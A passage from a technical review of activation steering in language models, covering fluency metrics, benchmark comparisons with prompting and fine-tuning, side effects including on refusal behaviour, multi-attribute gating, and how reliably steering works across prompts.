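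Fusion Steering is also the only method in this section that was evaluated for both factual accuracy and coherence on the same written answers. More of its outputs got the lowest of five grades than the unsteered model's outputs did. The unsteered model tended to write fluent but wrong answers, whereas the steered text sometimes became incoherent as it approached the correct answer. This trade-off is harder to see directly in the other studies. Li and colleagues and Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how far steering shifted the model's predictions, but Li and colleagues did so on ordinary web text rather than on the answers. Shen and colleagues appear to have scored fluency on 80 answers and truthfulness on a separate set of 72. TruthFlow's main results include informativeness but not fluency, and Yin and colleagues' main results for captions cover only hallucinated objects.

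## Fluency, capability and consistency across prompts

Most of the truthfulness studies did not measure steering's other effects on the answers they scored. Steering can break the text, make the model less capable, or cause unwanted changes in other behaviour. For example, if a developer adds a vector for carrots and a user asks for 17 × 6, the model may write "carrot is carrot is carrot", give the wrong product in a fluent sentence, or answer "102" and then refuse a harmless request that it would normally accept.

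A combined score can't distinguish a loss of relevance from a loss of fluency. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) takes the harmonic mean of its judge's scores for concept, instruction and fluency. An answer that strays from the question, with scores of 2, 1 and 2, gets 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5, the same as a clumsy answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1. None of the three scores measures arithmetic or safety.

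### How fluency measures mislead

Perplexity is the usual check for broken text, but repetitive text can pass it easily. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gives perplexities for five short texts, calculated with a separate model. The last column adds each text's type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

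| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A fact about London's population | 14.41 | 1.00 |
| The opening of a story about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The loop has the best perplexity. The worst belongs to a grammatical question, which is short and pairs two words that rarely go together.

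Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and a judge model's fluency scores, and 0.81 between the type-token ratio and those scores. The judge is a reasonable standard because it gave the same fluency score as a human reader for 1,004 of 1,188 texts. But the correlation compares 48 averages, one for each pairing of a model with a method, so it doesn't show that perplexity is useless for comparing steering strengths within one pairing. As strength increases within a pairing, perplexity may rise at first and then fall when the text starts repeating itself, so low perplexity is weak evidence of fluency unless repetition is also low.

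The type-token ratio can also be misleading. It falls as a text gets longer, because words such as "the" recur, and a string of unrelated words scores a perfect 1 if none repeats.

Sampling settings can also hide damage from steering, as the repetition penalty of 1.1 probably did in Eshraghi and colleagues' comparison of gates. Such a penalty typically divides the positive scores of tokens already in the text by 1.1. Suppose steering gives "carrot", which is already in the text, a score of 10, and "grows", which is not, a score of 9.5. If these are the only candidates, the chance of another "carrot" is 62%. The penalty lowers its score to 9.1 and the chance to 40%. The text may now stop repeating "carrot", but the steered activation that favoured the word is still just as distorted. Macocco and colleagues switched the penalty off, so their fluency scores include this damage.

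Researchers usually check for lost ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Macocco and colleagues object that it tests recognition of facts, which is unrelated to most steering goals, and that choosing an option shows little about how a model writes. Errors have more room to build up in a long worked solution. For example, when Bao and colleagues steered every token, Gemma 2 9B solved only 4.2% of the mathematics problems in their tests.

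### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Macocco and colleagues compared an instruction in the prompt, light fine-tuning and three static steering methods: Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) and Linear-AcT, which learns a linear map from unwanted activations to wanted ones. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models and SmolLM3, which range from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned versions have had further training to follow requests.

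One task was to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, into answers to vague requests like "Tell a story". The researchers generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens for each combination of concept, method and model. The other task was to reduce toxicity in answers to prompts written to provoke it.

On base models, whenever steering introduced the concept, the texts became much less fluent and strayed from the request, and many repeated the concept over and over. Of the three steering methods, CAA gave the best compromise between introducing the concept and preserving text quality, but prompting and fine-tuning introduced concepts more successfully and in better text. For toxicity, all three steering methods did better than prompting and fine-tuning.

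On instruction-tuned models, steering introduced concepts barely more often than no steering, though it still reduced toxicity somewhat. Fluency stayed close to the maximum. A fluency score means little without the size of the effect, because fluency also stays high when steering changes nothing.

This result matters because chat products use instruction-tuned models, but poorly chosen settings may explain part of it. The paper's main text describes a search over fine-tuning settings but not over steering strengths. Other teams have used steering to change refusals, honesty and tone in chat models. The safer conclusion is that a method that works on a base model may need new settings for the chat version, and that arbitrary concepts are hard to insert into a chat model's answers.

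In AxBench, Wu and colleagues steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards 500 concepts at each of two layers. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others. They also used AUC to measure how well each method detects a concept in text. The table gives averages over models and layers. LoReFT and LoRA are forms of lightweight fine-tuning, and ReFT-r1 trains one direction for both steering and detection.

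| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Even at its best strength, difference-in-means steering scored only about a quarter as high as prompting. Stronger steering steadily lowered the instruction-following score for every method, and at the earlier layers it eventually lowered the concept score too. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A dynamic system can avoid the probe's poor steering by using it only as the gate and making the edit with a different vector.

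Later work has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels their features. FLAS, which trains a network to compute displacements, outscored prompting on the smaller Gemma model. The AxBench result therefore applies to simple vectors added at a constant strength. The benchmark also tests only how well methods introduce concepts, the task on which prompting is strongest.

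### Side effects on other behaviour

Effective steering vectors can be much larger than the changes a model makes by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate from English to Spanish. They compared each vector with the natural change, which is the difference between the model's activations after correct examples of the task and after shuffled ones. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and edits the size of the natural change had little effect.

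Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, but Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. A steering effect therefore doesn't prove that a vector is specific to its behaviour. Shih and colleagues tested only these two settings, which they chose because steering worked well there. The comparison doesn't measure harm, but edits this far outside the normal range could plausibly disturb other behaviour.

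*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures such disturbance by dividing the rise in the target word's probability by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering on 50 unrelated prompts. If two vectors both raise the probability by 0.3 and their divergences are 0.1 and 0.6, their efficiencies are 3 and 0.5. The ratio doesn't show whether the other changes were harmful, and a test on 50 ordinary prompts could easily miss a change in how the model handles dangerous requests.

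Safety behaviour needs a separate test because a vector added for another purpose can overlap with the direction for refusal. Suppose a vector for a cheerful tone has length one and a cosine similarity of −0.2 with the refusal direction. Adding it at strength 10 lowers the refusal reading by 2. Deliberate edits can push refusals either way, as Lee and colleagues' refusal vector and PID Steering did. Developers should test any new vector on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful. A gate prevents the side effect only if it stays shut on those requests, and a gate that responds to tone may open on some of them.

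### Steering several attributes at once

Conflicts are more likely when a system adds several vectors. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "How has immigration harmed the job market?" A model steered only to be helpful may accept the question's premise, and one steered only to be unbiased may decline to answer. In this example, adding both vectors to every token let helpfulness dominate and made the answer more biased.

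Their method, MAT-STEER, gives each attribute its own soft gate:

h' = h + Σ Gₜ(h)·θₜ, with Gₜ(h) = sigmoid(wₜ·h + bₜ)

Here t indexes attributes, not tokens, θₜ is the steering vector for attribute t, and wₜ and bₜ are learned. The gate for bias should open wide on the word "harmed", and both gates should stay nearly shut on "the". Training moves the activations of bad examples towards those of good ones. It also penalises gates that open on good examples, gates that open more than necessary on bad ones, and vectors that are not perpendicular to one another. After each edit, the method rescales the activation to its original length.

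Making steering vectors perpendicular reduces interference between them. If two vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of −0.5, adding both to the model's internal state raises its projection onto each by only 0.5, compared with 1 if they are perpendicular. This holds only at the steered layer because later layers can mix the two effects again.

The MAT-STEER paper tested Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4 rated the answers on the same five attributes, and the answer with the higher average won. MAT-STEER won 71.6% of comparisons against ITI, 67.6% against prompting with examples, 59.8% against fine-tuning and 55.8% against LITO, the strongest steering baseline. An answer can win on average while scoring lower on one attribute, and longer, more complex answers score higher on two of the five.

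These win rates compare whole methods, so they don't show how much the gates contribute. MAT-STEER edits the tokens of the user's query, so its results are evidence for selecting which tokens to edit in a prompt, but not for doing so in an answer.

### The same vector on different prompts

An average effect can hide opposite effects on individual prompts. If steering has an effect of +3 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, the average is +1, which looks like modest success.

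Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this pattern in many behaviours. They applied CAA to two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how the score of the wanted answer minus the score of the unwanted one changed with steering strength. In several datasets, steering shifted the model towards the unwanted answer on almost half of the questions.

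Steering varied across prompts partly because of how the answers were labelled, which was irrelevant to the behaviour. Some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was labelled B, and others when it was labelled A, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data. A behaviour's steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat moved about a third of samples in the opposite direction to the one intended, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Changing the format of the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Seven formats produced vectors that often pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A better predictor of reliability was whether the differences within pairs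 of training examples pointed the same way. When these differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that one straight direction is too simple to represent many behaviours.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

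SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance of wanted examples + total variance of unwanted examples)

In the toy model from the first section, the means are 1 apart and the total variances are 0.2 and 0.5, so the ratio is 1/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 1.4. Across all models and datasets, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, accounting for 58% of the variance. In artificial data with a known true direction, the difference in means was also closer to that direction when the ratio was higher.

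A developer can compute this ratio before generating any steered text, but it describes the dataset as a whole and doesn't show which prompts will move the wrong way. The evidence comes from multiple-choice scores, which can shift in the wrong direction without changing the chosen answer. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test fluency.

### Whether dynamic rules reduce the variation

For small edits, the effect on prompt i is roughly α·sᵢ, where α is the steering strength and sᵢ is the prompt's sensitivity, which may be negative. Halving α turns effects of +3 and −1 into +1.5 and −0.5, which halves both the average and the spread but still moves the second prompt the wrong way. A gate makes steering more consistent only if it applies less steering to prompts with a negative sᵢ. At best, it leaves those prompts unsteered. Moving them the right way requires a different direction, such as the vector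 TruthFlow computes for each question.

The closest experimental evidence is about steering strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. A judge model labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The best range of strengths varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

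The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the label from the difference in activations between steered and unsteered runs on the same text, over the first six tokens. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the information it used. It recognised at least 87% of over-steered answers but often mistook successful ones for under-steered ones.

A search used these predictions to choose which strengths to try for each prompt. With up to 20 tries, it achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It also succeeded clearly more often than using one fixed strength per concept, chosen on training prompts. Part of that advantage comes from making more attempts, because the search succeeds on a prompt if any of its tries passes the judge, while the fixed strength gets one try. A live system normally gets one attempt too, although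 it could use the same early warning to restart an answer at another strength.

Fan and colleagues did not test rules that change the edit from token to token. The experiments on gates and controllers described earlier report average effects and quality. They do not compare how many prompts move the wrong way when static and dynamic steering have the same average effect, so they cannot show whether dynamic rules reduce variation across prompts or only the average harm.

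### Steering less or steering better

Dynamic steering may do less damage simply because it applies less steering. A random gate that steered half of the tokens preserved most of the reduction in toxicity, which supports this explanation. The main evidence that choosing which tokens to steer helps comes from the matched-budget tests, in which gates based on alignment outperformed random ones.

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for choosing which dimensions to edit. They steered one attention head of LLaMA2-7B-Chat on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.5% without steering, 71.6% with ITI and 73.7% with SADI. Both methods edit whole blocks of activations. Editing only one of the head's 128 dimensions gave 74.5%, while editing some of the others made the model worse. That dimension was the best of 32 they tried, so chance may account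 for part of its lead. Their full method, AUSteer, instead chooses dimensions that consistently separate good from bad training examples. They report that AUSteer edits at most 100 dimensions and beats methods that edit far more.

Editing a few numbers in an activation can change it more than editing many. Changing one number by 10 moves the activation a distance of 10, while changing 100 numbers by 0.5 each moves it only 5. A comparison of methods at equal amounts of intervention therefore has to specify whether it matches the number of tokens edited, the number of dimensions edited or the total distance moved.

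Such a comparison shows whether a gate steers at the right times, but it can omit the most important baseline, a weaker static vector. The analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues implies that steering every token weakly can do less damage than steering half of them strongly. A gate could therefore perform better than a random gate and still perform worse than static steering at a lower strength. Eshraghi and colleagues kept the strength fixed, so their results can't rule this out.

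To settle whether dynamic steering is better than static steering or only weaker, researchers would adjust the strength of each method until all of them produced the same average change in behaviour on the same prompts. If dynamic steering does less harm only because it steers less, a static vector weakened to match it will do equally little harm. A better method would still preserve more of the model's fluency or ability, cause fewer side effects, or shift behaviour the wrong way on fewer prompts.

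Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues came close to this design when they tuned static steering and their soft token gate, DSAS, under the same limits on damage. But they measured the damage on harmless text, so their results don't show whether choosing which tokens to steer within a single answer works better than a well-tuned static vector.
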